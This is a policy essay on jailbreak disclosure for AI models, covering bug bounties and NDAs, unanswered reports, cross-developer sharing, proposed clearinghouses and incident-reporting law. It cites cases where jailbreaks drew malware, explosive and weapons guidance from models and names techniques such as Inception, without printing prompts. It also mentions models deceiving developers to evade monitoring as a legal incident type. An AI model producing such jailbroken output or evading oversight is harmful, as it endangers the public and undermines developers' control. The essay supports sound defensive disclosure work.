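OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find, are too trivial to pay for. But the exclusion isn't limited to trivial cases, so it could also cover a technique that produces working malware.

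OpenAI may have made the rule so broad because of the number of reports, though its announcement gives no reason. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 jailbreaks in the company's catalogue worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, where the suspension cut the testing short. 0DIN's counts are unverified, and many of the entries may be variants of one another. Even so, a developer that paid for every working jailbreak could receive a hundred reports from one firm. Requiring a minimum severity would reduce the number of reports without turning away the dangerous ones.

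OpenAI handles biology jailbreaks through private bounties that it opens from time to time. Past bounties covered ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Researchers have to apply, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to bounties that open for only a month or two and cover one product or a very specific kind of attack. Someone who finds a biology jailbreak between bounties has to wait for the next one, which leaves the jailbreak open in the meantime, or look for a contact inside the company, which most people don't have. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do have such contacts and report that they have needed them to get developers' attention.

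### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google relies on the reporting tools built into its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. The user can also file a legal complaint explaining why the answer was unlawful in their country, but Google warns that it may take no action.

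These tools let users report bad answers but have no place to describe the technique that produced them. Google's reviewers would see one dangerous answer and couldn't easily tell whether the user got it by luck or had a method that works on hundreds of other questions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices. Its Summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades are a poor guide to how easily an outsider can report a jailbreak, because the category covers much more than jailbreak reports. Google, for example, has no channel for jailbreaks comparable to Anthropic's but received the same grade.

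### What the agreements forbid

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may tell people that the programme exists and that they are in it. They may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without permission, "even resolved ones". They must also keep information about the test questions, safeguards, models and other participants confidential. OpenAI's rule, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, is at least as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

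Neither rule, as published or quoted, has an end date. A participant still needs consent to write about a jailbreak that the developer fixed two years ago. On a plain reading, participants also can't reveal that a fix took six months, that the developer rejected a report, or that a jailbreak still works. Anthropic, however, may indefinitely use and publish everything participants submit. The company therefore decides whether the public hears about a finding and how it is described.

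The agreements may also prevent a researcher from warning other developers. Suppose Priya joins a bounty at Larkfield AI, the invented company, and signs an NDA with Anthropic's wording. She reports a universal jailbreak, then discovers that it also works on a competitor's model. She could argue that the NDA doesn't cover what she did with the competitor's model. But to warn the competitor, she would have to describe the technique she promised not to disclose, and she would need a lawyer to tell her whether her argument holds. Larkfield could consent, but it has no obligation to answer her request quickly. If Priya says nothing to avoid the risk of breaching the NDA, the competitor's customers stay exposed.

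Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this situation legally ambiguous, which seems right. They say more firmly that nearly all existing NDAs stop researchers from reporting jailbreaks to governments. The published summary of Anthropic's terms contains no exception for bodies such as AISI or CAISI, but the full agreement that participants sign could include one.

Anthropic's rules for software flaws explicitly allow reports to other companies, so its stricter biology terms look deliberate. Anthropic might justify them by arguing that biology is more dangerous.

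### Why a developer might insist on silence

Publishing a working technique is dangerous, and the model's answers may also contain instructions for causing harm. A tester who has saved those answers still has them after the developer blocks the technique. It is therefore reasonable for an agreement to cover the answers permanently, and probably few researchers, if any, would need to publish them.

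Unlike ordinary attackers, bounty participants also receive Anthropic's test questions, and they may learn how the safeguards behave on a model alias set aside for testing. If a participant published the questions, other people could prepare answers or attacks for them, and Anthropic would have to write new ones before it could trust its results.

These reasons are much weaker for keeping a jailbreak's severity and repair time confidential, which the agreements also require. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't know the companies' motives, but they conclude that the current NDAs protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public.

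The agreements may also keep capable people away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own faults, especially when payment isn't certain. Users of the forum Hacker News similarly objected that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report. One wrote that the work fit their interests well but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

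Forum comments are weak evidence that skilled researchers are staying away, since anyone can post them. Anthropic's bounties have attracted hundreds of thousands of attempts, although a few people could have made many of them. A developer could test whether permanent NDAs deter skilled researchers by running two otherwise similar bounties, one with a permanent NDA and one with an NDA that expires, and comparing who applies.

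Academics have a more concrete reason not to sign, since a permanent NDA would stop them from publishing even after the developer has had time to respond. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025), teaching material from a major language technology conference series, recommends coordinated disclosure, commonly with 30 to 90 days for the developer to respond, and says ACL venues have required it since April 2025. An academic who refuses to sign still needs someone at the company to notify, which is difficult if the bounty is the developer's only serious channel.

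Some researchers publish without waiting for permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X. They also cite the case of an independent researcher who recently disclosed six vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products as a warning about legal threats and broken commitments. An NDA binds only the people who sign it, so terms that drive researchers away can leave a developer with less control over publication than narrower terms would.

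### The narrower terms proposed in August 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to keep covering the full prompts and the harmful answers. They propose three main changes:

- Researchers could describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the jailbreak or an agreed period has passed.
- They could tell government institutions.
- They could report a jailbreak that affects several developers' models to each of those developers.

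They also want bounties to stay open all year and to cover several kinds of harm, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first change would depend on what "high level" means. With many software flaws, a researcher can name the affected product and the type of error without revealing how to exploit it. But a jailbreak can be so simple that a reader could reconstruct it from one sentence, in which case there may be no safe way to summarise it, even without the prompt. The agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by listing what a researcher may always publish after the deadline, such as the model, the subject, the severity, the date of the report and whether the jailbreak still worked in the researcher's last test.

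Publishing after an agreed period is riskier when the developer still has no fix, because the news could attract attackers. But if the researcher has to wait for a fix, the developer can prevent publication by never finishing one. A compromise would be to give the developer one extension, for a stated reason, and then let the researcher publish everything on the list except the model's name.

Letting researchers share a jailbreak with governments and other developers is easier to defend than letting them publish it, because these recipients can test or repair models without publishing anything. The main danger is that more people will know a working jailbreak. A researcher could first tell another developer only that a serious jailbreak affects its model, and send the prompt once the developer has provided a secure way to receive it.

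Anthropic's cyber channel already meets most of these conditions, apart from payment. Its weak point is the requirement to coordinate timing. In its policy for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to disclose nothing until they have its written confirmation, and sets no deadline for its reply. If the cyber channel works the same way, a researcher could have the right to publish but wait indefinitely to use it. Transluce avoids this by setting its own 60-day deadline, which it can do because it hasn't promised to wait for the developer.

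### Safe harbour for researchers

To check whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it to. This breaks the developer's usage rules, and the developer's monitoring can't easily distinguish the researcher from someone who wants the weapon. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow its guidelines.

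Anthropic makes this promise in its policy for software flaws. Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and the report can't come with threats or a demand for money. The policy excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise also protects someone who finds one and emails it to Anthropic, as the company asks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this uncertainty could make researchers afraid to report at all. They don't cite a case of a developer suing someone over a good-faith jailbreak report, so researchers' fear may be greater than the actual legal risk.

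Researchers probably worry more often about losing their accounts than about being sued. Anthropic's promise covers legal action but doesn't mention bans, so a researcher who tests biology questions on a personal account could lose access to a tool they use for work. The biology bounty reduces this problem by giving participants a separate route to the model for authorised testing. A public form can't do that, because researchers fill it in after testing.

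A developer could solve most of this by adding one sentence to its policy that gives good-faith reports of jailbreaks the same protection as reports of software flaws. It could also promise to review any ban if the researcher reported the jailbreak within a few days of finding it. Without the time limit, a criminal could wait until they lost their account and then claim to have been doing research.

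### What happens after someone reports

The clearest failure is probably SpaceXAI's response to Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report. By August 2026 he had received only an automated reply, although he had used the mailbox that the company's own bounty terms direct people to. Even if SpaceXAI acted on the report without telling him, he couldn't know whether he needed to contact someone else.

Anthropic has faced similar complaints about missing replies. In a test on 6 February 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests AI models, got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce malware and instructions for an explosive. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, said that Mindgard reported the problem on 17 April, heard nothing and decided to publish, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude spiega come costruire esplosivi*. Mindgard had waited ten weeks to report the jailbreak, so it could have gone unfixed for much of the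 spring regardless of what Anthropic did. But Anthropic asks outsiders to email it their jailbreaks, and it should be able to acknowledge one from a professional testing firm.

Better-connected researchers do get replies. But even FAR.AI, which tests many developers' models before release, finds that developers set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

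These cases don't show how often reports go unanswered. Someone who gets a quick, helpful reply has little reason to write an article about it, and someone who has signed an NDA may not be allowed to. The public cases therefore lean towards failed reports from people who never signed one. They do show that serious reports sometimes go unanswered, even at a company with several reporting channels.

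#### The December 2026 complaint against Anthropic

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reports a December 2026 complaint from a researcher who had found seven ways of jailbreaking language models, two of which worked on Claude. He told Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried one of the two again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He also complained that the company wasn't answering his messages.

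The researcher is probably David Kuszmar. iGuRu.gr attributes the complaint to an article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, AInauten News' summary of that article, names him. The researcher retested a technique called Inception, and Christopher Cullen of the coordination centre CERT/CC credits Kuszmar with reporting a jailbreak of that name.

According to iGuRu.gr, the researcher described the techniques in July together with people from CERT, but he may have reported them to Anthropic at a different time. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had already described the general idea behind Inception in April 2025 and warned that it affected a number of AI services. If the December prompts used the same technique, it still worked on Claude more than 19 months after that warning.

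The claim rests on the researcher's own retest, and how serious it is depends on what Claude wrote. Across all the models, the seven techniques produced instructions for making firebombs and methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. The worst of these answers may not have come from Claude. Anthropic puts its strongest safeguards around a few subjects, so it might have treated jailbreaks on some other subjects as a low priority. That could justify leaving a jailbreak open, but it wouldn't justify calling it resolved.

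A less damaging explanation is that Anthropic fixed the jailbreak on the model available at the time and the weakness returned with a later one. Another is that "resolved" meant only that somebody had closed the ticket, as Dana did at Larkfield. The researcher reportedly argued that even the most basic blacklist should have caught the prompts, and blocking them word for word would indeed have been easy. It is more troubling that nobody at Anthropic may have been rerunning the prompts at all, since a routine retest of old reports would have found the problem before he did.

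## Sharing jailbreaks between developers

Lauren McIlvenny, a security expert quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, says that people who report AI flaws often send them to a single vendor. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may do this without checking whether it works on other companies' models. The vendor fixes its own model, and the other companies may not hear of the technique until someone publishes or uses it.

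A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak has little immediate reason to share it with other developers. Sharing takes staff time, protects a competitor's customers and reveals that the developer's own model had the weakness. Every developer would probably be better off if they all shared, but each saves effort by leaving the sharing to others.

Someone also has to test which models are vulnerable, because jailbreaks transfer unevenly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same 11 attacks on eight open-weight models. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11% to 19% overall. The share rose by an average of about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models but fell on three of the five larger ones. The sample is small, but a coordinator who assumed that every model was vulnerable would send many useless warnings,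 and each warning gives more people a working jailbreak.

### One jailbreak and three companies

Suppose a researcher called Ines finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three invented companies, Larkfield AI, Norbeck and Tallis. Larkfield can retrain a classifier in 5 days. Norbeck needs 20 days because its first attempt blocks too many honest customers. Tallis has no classifier for the subject and needs 75 days to retrain the model itself. Ines plans to publish the technique after a 45-day embargo.

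The table gives the number of days each model remains vulnerable after the technique becomes public, if the company starts work on a fix when Ines tells it or when she publishes.

| What Ines does | Larkfield | Norbeck | Tallis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells only Larkfield, publishes on day 45 | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| Tells all three, publishes on day 45 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Tells all three, but Larkfield announces the technique on day 5 | 0 | 15 | 70 |
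| Tells all three, publishes after the last repair on day 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling all three companies at the start removes Norbeck's exposure and more than half of Tallis's. But most of this benefit disappears if Larkfield breaks the embargo to show how quickly it fixed the problem.

The table counts only the danger from publication, which is why waiting for Tallis looks best there. Whatever Ines does, anyone who finds the technique independently can use it on Tallis's model for 75 days. Waiting lets the slowest company decide when the public hears about the jailbreak, and Tallis might never finish. Ines could instead allow one extension, with a final date of day 90.

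On day 45 she could still announce that a serious jailbreak exists, without describing it. But if she said that Larkfield and Norbeck had fixed it, attackers might guess that Tallis was still vulnerable, because there are so few leading developers.

Larkfield doesn't need to hold back its repair until the other developers are ready. With ordinary software, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what a patch changed, so vendors have a reason to release their patches together. Larkfield's classifier runs on its own servers, so attackers can observe only that some prompts have stopped working.

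### The routes that exist

| Route | Who can submit a jailbreak | Who receives it | Public information about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Other members | General statements, no counts |
| CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) | Anyone | Vendors that its staff contact | Notes on individual flaws |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients the reporter chooses, of which few are connected so far | No figures known |
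| 0DIN | Researchers, for a bounty | Vendors and paying customers | Number of published and unpublished reports |

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that later drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, signed a voluntary agreement to share information. They had spent the previous year defining its scope with their lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum began with exchanges among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

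The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits what members may share to information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, or capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Jailbreaks count as weaknesses. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and generating training data to fix known gaps. Google could therefore train a classifier on a jailbreak that Anthropic had shared, but presumably couldn't use the jailbreak in an advertisement criticising Anthropic.

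In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* listed "jailbreak repositories" among the things members had exchanged through the channel. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. But it did not say how many jailbreaks members had shared, which companies had contributed them or how soon after discovery they had done so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members exchange new jailbreaks every week or have handed over one old collection.

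Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. This seems easy to do, because the number of jailbreaks shared each quarter and the typical delay before sharing would be of almost no use to an attacker.

Competitors cooperate through the Forum when they have a common interest. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information there about competitors that train models on the outputs of US models. OpenAI confirmed it takes part. US officials estimate that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year, so each company gains directly from better detection. A company that warns a competitor about a jailbreak gains less, and only if the competitor shares jailbreaks in return. The cooperation on copying is good evidence that lawyers can make exchanges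 between competitors possible, but weaker evidence that companies promptly share their newest jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI was not among the six companies, although its Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's comparison. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with AI companies that aren't members. An independent researcher like Ines also has no way to submit a report under the agreement, so she has to rely on the company she tells to share it with the others.

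### CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is the closest thing to a neutral coordinator. It receives reports through a platform called VINCE. Its experts and the institute's AI security response team review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the vendors involved. Carnegie Mellon says the two groups can also check other platforms for the same weakness, assign it a CVE entry and publish a note about it.

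The centre has published at least one note on jailbreaks, in April 2025. It can tell vendors about a flaw and warn the public, but the vendors still have to repair their models. The December 2026 complaint against Anthropic suggests that they may not do so, or that a repair may not last.

On 1 July 2026, researchers from several universities and companies released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool meant to make it easier to reach organisations like CERT/CC. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. They found some coordination between organisations in eight of them, including security programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

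The 12 systems also ask for different information. One form has 7 fields and another has 53. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

In FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in one form of up to 30 fields, six of which are required. The tool turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read, and it suggests recipients based on the models involved. The researcher can send the report to those recipients or only download it. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default.

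The form also asks for details that many other forms omit. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name is often not enough, because a model such as Claude comes in several versions and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Each may have different safeguards, so a developer that tests the wrong one might mistakenly conclude that a jailbreak doesn't work.

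At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It also leaves the hardest work to the recipients, who have to check the jailbreak, agree on an embargo and follow up on repairs. Easy distribution could make a working jailbreak public, because the suggested recipients can include public incident databases. Anyone reporting one should check the list before sending the report.

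### 0DIN and paid early access

0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, buys jailbreaks for any company's models. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 published reports and 796 hidden ones, so about 90% are unpublished. Paying customers get "hundreds of days of early access" to the same reports that vendors use to fix their systems.

0DIN pays for jailbreaks that most developers' own programmes exclude, which gives researchers a legitimate alternative to a black market. They can be paid even if the developer doesn't want to hear about the problem. Customers who build products on someone else's model can add their own filters while they wait for the developer to fix it. For example, a bank with a customer-service chatbot might block a technique weeks before the model's developer does.

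But the subscription is worth less once a report is public, so 0DIN has a financial reason to publish late. There is no evidence that this is why it delays reports, and it may be waiting for slow vendors or withholding techniques that remain dangerous. Still, a delay of hundreds of days is far longer than the usual embargo of up to 90 days. If every affected vendor has fixed its models by day 90, keeping the report secret after that benefits 0DIN's subscription business at least as much as the public.

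Selling early access also means that more people have working jailbreaks. Anyone on a customer's staff who can read the reports could leak or misuse a technique that still works. The arrangement's safety therefore depends heavily on how carefully 0DIN chooses its customers and how many reports it shows each one.

All ten published reports shown on 0DIN's page are graded low severity. 0DIN may be holding serious jailbreaks back for longer, or most of its collection may be minor. It could settle the question by publishing how many hidden reports it has at each severity level and how many of those jailbreaks still work.

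0DIN could also keep most of the commercial benefit with less risk. Many customers mainly need to know whether their own product is vulnerable, so 0DIN could run the attacks for them and report the results without sharing the prompts. It could then promise to publish each jailbreak report within a fixed time after the last vendor fixes the flaw, unless the technique was still too dangerous to describe.

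### Proposals for a common coordinator

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes adapting coordinated disclosure to AI. The process includes adjudication, a formal way to decide whether a reported problem is a valid flaw. This would be useful for jailbreaks, since a developer can otherwise dismiss a report by saying that the model behaved as intended.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, made a broader proposal with three parts:

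- Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules for testing.
- Developers would accept reports on many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
- New infrastructure would distribute reports to everyone who needs them.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose that the standard report identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, it should also include how often the bad answer appears. This would help the three companies in Ines's case. If her prompt works 18 times in 20 on Larkfield's model and once in 20 on Norbeck's, Norbeck would know that failing to reproduce the jailbreak once doesn't mean its model is safe.

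They call the organisation that distributes the reports a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send the reports to developers, companies that host models, makers of apps and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the embargo and help handle requests for more time. Ines would no longer have to negotiate with Tallis herself, and Tallis would have to justify its 75 days to someone who knew that its competitors had needed 5 and 20 days. FLARE-AI provides the standard report and some of the distribution, but it doesn't set embargoes.

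Barton-Cooper and Gleave add grading, payment and published results. Their clearinghouse would be an independent organisation that handled a jailbreak from the first report to publication:

1. It accepts reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are, and has them sign an NDA with narrower terms than today's.
2. It grades the jailbreak on a scale developed with the leading developers, with specialists checking the most serious answers.
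3. It notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.
4. It helps developers share repairs, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
5. When the embargo ends, it helps the researcher publish and pays a bounty funded by the participating developers.
6. It publishes how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

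The published figures would be the biggest change for outsiders. In Ines's case, customers could compare repair times of 5, 20 and 75 days for the same jailbreak, which is much fairer than comparing repair times for different ones. The figures would also have to cover jailbreaks that have not yet been fixed.

A clearinghouse that depends on developers' money might hesitate to publish figures that embarrass its largest funder. Fixed contributions, agreed several years ahead, would make it harder for an unhappy company to pressure the clearinghouse.

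### A store of working jailbreaks

A clearinghouse that held working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising reports creates this risk, and FLARE-AI partly avoids it by not storing reports. A clearinghouse can't avoid it as easily, because it needs the prompts to grade jailbreaks and show developers what to fix. Even OpenAI failed to keep the Hacktron researchers out of its internal code, and a new nonprofit would probably have a smaller security budget.

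Restricting access is one way to guard such a collection. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark of open-weight models, withholds its attack prompts and code from the public but makes them available to authorised reviewers. One of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks this way. However, the attacks use known techniques, so a thief would gain less from them than from new jailbreaks that developers hadn't fixed.

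A clearinghouse could also store fewer prompts. Suppose it receives 100 serious jailbreaks a year and deletes each prompt once the last affected developer has fixed the problem, on average 75 days after the clearinghouse receives it. It would hold about 20 prompts at any time (100 × 75/365), compared with 500 after five years if it deleted nothing. Developers could store the old prompts they need for retesting, and the clearinghouse could keep only the grades and dates. It would then have to give up hosting shared training data, or at least keep that data somewhere else.

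Even 20 unfixed jailbreaks in a clearinghouse would be valuable to a thief. But without a clearinghouse, the same jailbreaks would still be on researchers' laptops and in the inboxes of the companies that heard about them. A small, well-guarded clearinghouse seems worth the added risk if it gets serious jailbreaks fixed weeks earlier, but probably not for minor ones.

### Open-weight models

An embargo gives developers time to fix their models, but they can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If Tallis had released its model's weights, some copies would remain vulnerable to the jailbreak even if Ines waited much longer than 75 days.

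Secrecy also protects open-weight models less than closed ones. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise. An attacker who can strip the refusal training from a copy of Tallis's model hardly needs Ines's technique, so publishing the technique would mainly endanger closed models that it still works on.

The coordinator should therefore base the embargo on the possible repairs, including those that companies hosting open-weight models can make. These companies can put a classifier in front of a model they didn't develop. Longpre and Appel's plan to notify hosting services as well as developers would help, though telling so many hosts could make the technique harder to keep secret.

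### Would competitors take part?

Companies may worry that competition regulators will object to cooperation between rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement suggests that they can manage this risk by limiting what they share and how recipients may use it. Companies may worry more about what happens to the information after they share it. The Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and that companies will share less if doing so triggers a duty to report to regulators.

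The clearinghouse would deliberately create some of these fears by notifying governments and publishing each model's results, so a company that found a jailbreak in its own model might tell nobody. This is a strong objection to making the clearinghouse the only channel, but it applies much less to jailbreaks found by outsiders such as Ines, who can send her report whether or not Larkfield approves. The clearinghouse could start with reports like hers, while companies continued to exchange their own findings through the Forum and published only the totals.

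A voluntary clearinghouse also has to decide whether to warn developers that don't join. Warning them lets them benefit without contributing, but not warning them leaves their users exposed. The clearinghouse should probably warn them, since its purpose is to protect the public, and accept that some companies will contribute less than their share.

A warning from a clearinghouse helps only if the developer acts on it, and it might get no more response than Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI did. Lack of information also isn't always the problem. FAR.AI's successful attacks on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on public techniques, which Google, a Forum member, could have read about like anyone else.

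An attacker can choose which model to use, so the developers with the weakest safeguards matter a great deal. If three companies promptly fix a jailbreak but a fourth with an equally capable model ignores the warning, the fixes achieve little. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". The subtitle is too strong for tasks that only the most capable models can do, since jailbreaking a less capable model won't help with those.

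A clearinghouse couldn't force that company to repair its model, but it could publish the date of the warning and say that the company hadn't replied. Doing so wouldn't require the company's consent or reveal the technique.

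## What the law requires developers to report

A developer doesn't have to report a jailbreak as an incident under the EU's AI Act or any of the three US state laws on the most capable AI models if it has no sign that anyone has misused the jailbreak. This is true even if the developer has confirmed that the jailbreak works on a model it sells. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it may still have to revise a confidential report that it gives to regulators. These conclusions are based on the wording of the legal texts, and a court or regulator could interpret some of the vaguer definitions differently.

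### What counts as an incident in the three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. All three cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

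The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. Any of four events counts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

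The first three require harm, so an unused jailbreak can't qualify under them. The fourth doesn't, but it covers a model that deceives its developer, and in a jailbreak the user is usually the one who gets around the safeguards. A jailbroken model that disguises its answers to get past a classifier might come close, but the definition excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, which would rule out many red-team findings.

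A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

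The condition about human oversight could exclude many attacks that rely on jailbreaks. If a criminal directs a jailbroken model step by step and causes $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that the attack falls outside the definition because a human supervised it. The argument would be weaker if the criminal gave the model a target and left it to work alone.

The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. Anthropic's main argument in June, that weaker models could produce the same output as Fable 5, would not meet this condition.

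### The EU's two kinds of report

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. CSET lists this as one of four obligations, along with evaluating models, assessing and reducing their risks, and keeping them secure. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act does not require mere "incidents" to be reported.

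The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It also commits signatories to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update this report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include near misses, as well as developments suggesting that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

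A universal jailbreak could easily be such a development. If a company told the AI Office that a model was safe to sell because its biology classifiers had withstood expert attack, a technique that reliably defeats those classifiers would remove much of the justification. But if the company's first report already assumed that some universal jailbreaks existed, and relied on monitoring and account bans to limit the damage, the company could argue that finding one changed nothing. Companies that admit more in their first report may therefore have to update it less often.

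The deadline for updates is also loose. A signatory must complete an update within a "reasonable" time and then give the AI Office access to it within five business days after it is "confirmed." An update is confirmed only once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require, so a slow internal review delays the start of the five days.

Signing the Code is optional, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Those that sign are presumed to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access to models or a recall. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations and safeguards, which the AI Office can request. An official who suspected that a company's model had an unfixed jailbreak could therefore ask about it, even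 if the company had no duty to report it.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| Rules | Deadline for an incident report | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it did | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
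| Illinois | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, under the Code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Under Article 101 of the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

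The state penalties apply only to large developers, and only a state's attorney general can sue to collect them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This requirement applies only once there is a critical safety incident, so it isn't a general duty to warn people about dangerous jailbreaks.

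The public may learn little from these reports. The states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### One biology jailbreak under all four sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the red team at the fictional company Larkfield AI confirms a universal jailbreak that gets its deployed flagship model to give expert-level help with biological weapons. Larkfield's revenue and model are large enough for every rule to apply. It sells the model in all three states and the EU, and it has signed the Code. It searches its stored conversations and finds no misuse.

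| What Larkfield knows | California, New York and Illinois | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak works, with no known misuse | No incident report | No incident report, but probably an updated Model Report |
| Someone used it to get weapon instructions, with no known attack | No incident report | No incident report, but a stronger case for an update |
| The model's help led to an attack that killed three people | Unclear | Report within 10 days |
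| The model's help led to an attack that killed 60 people | Report within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | Report within 10 days |

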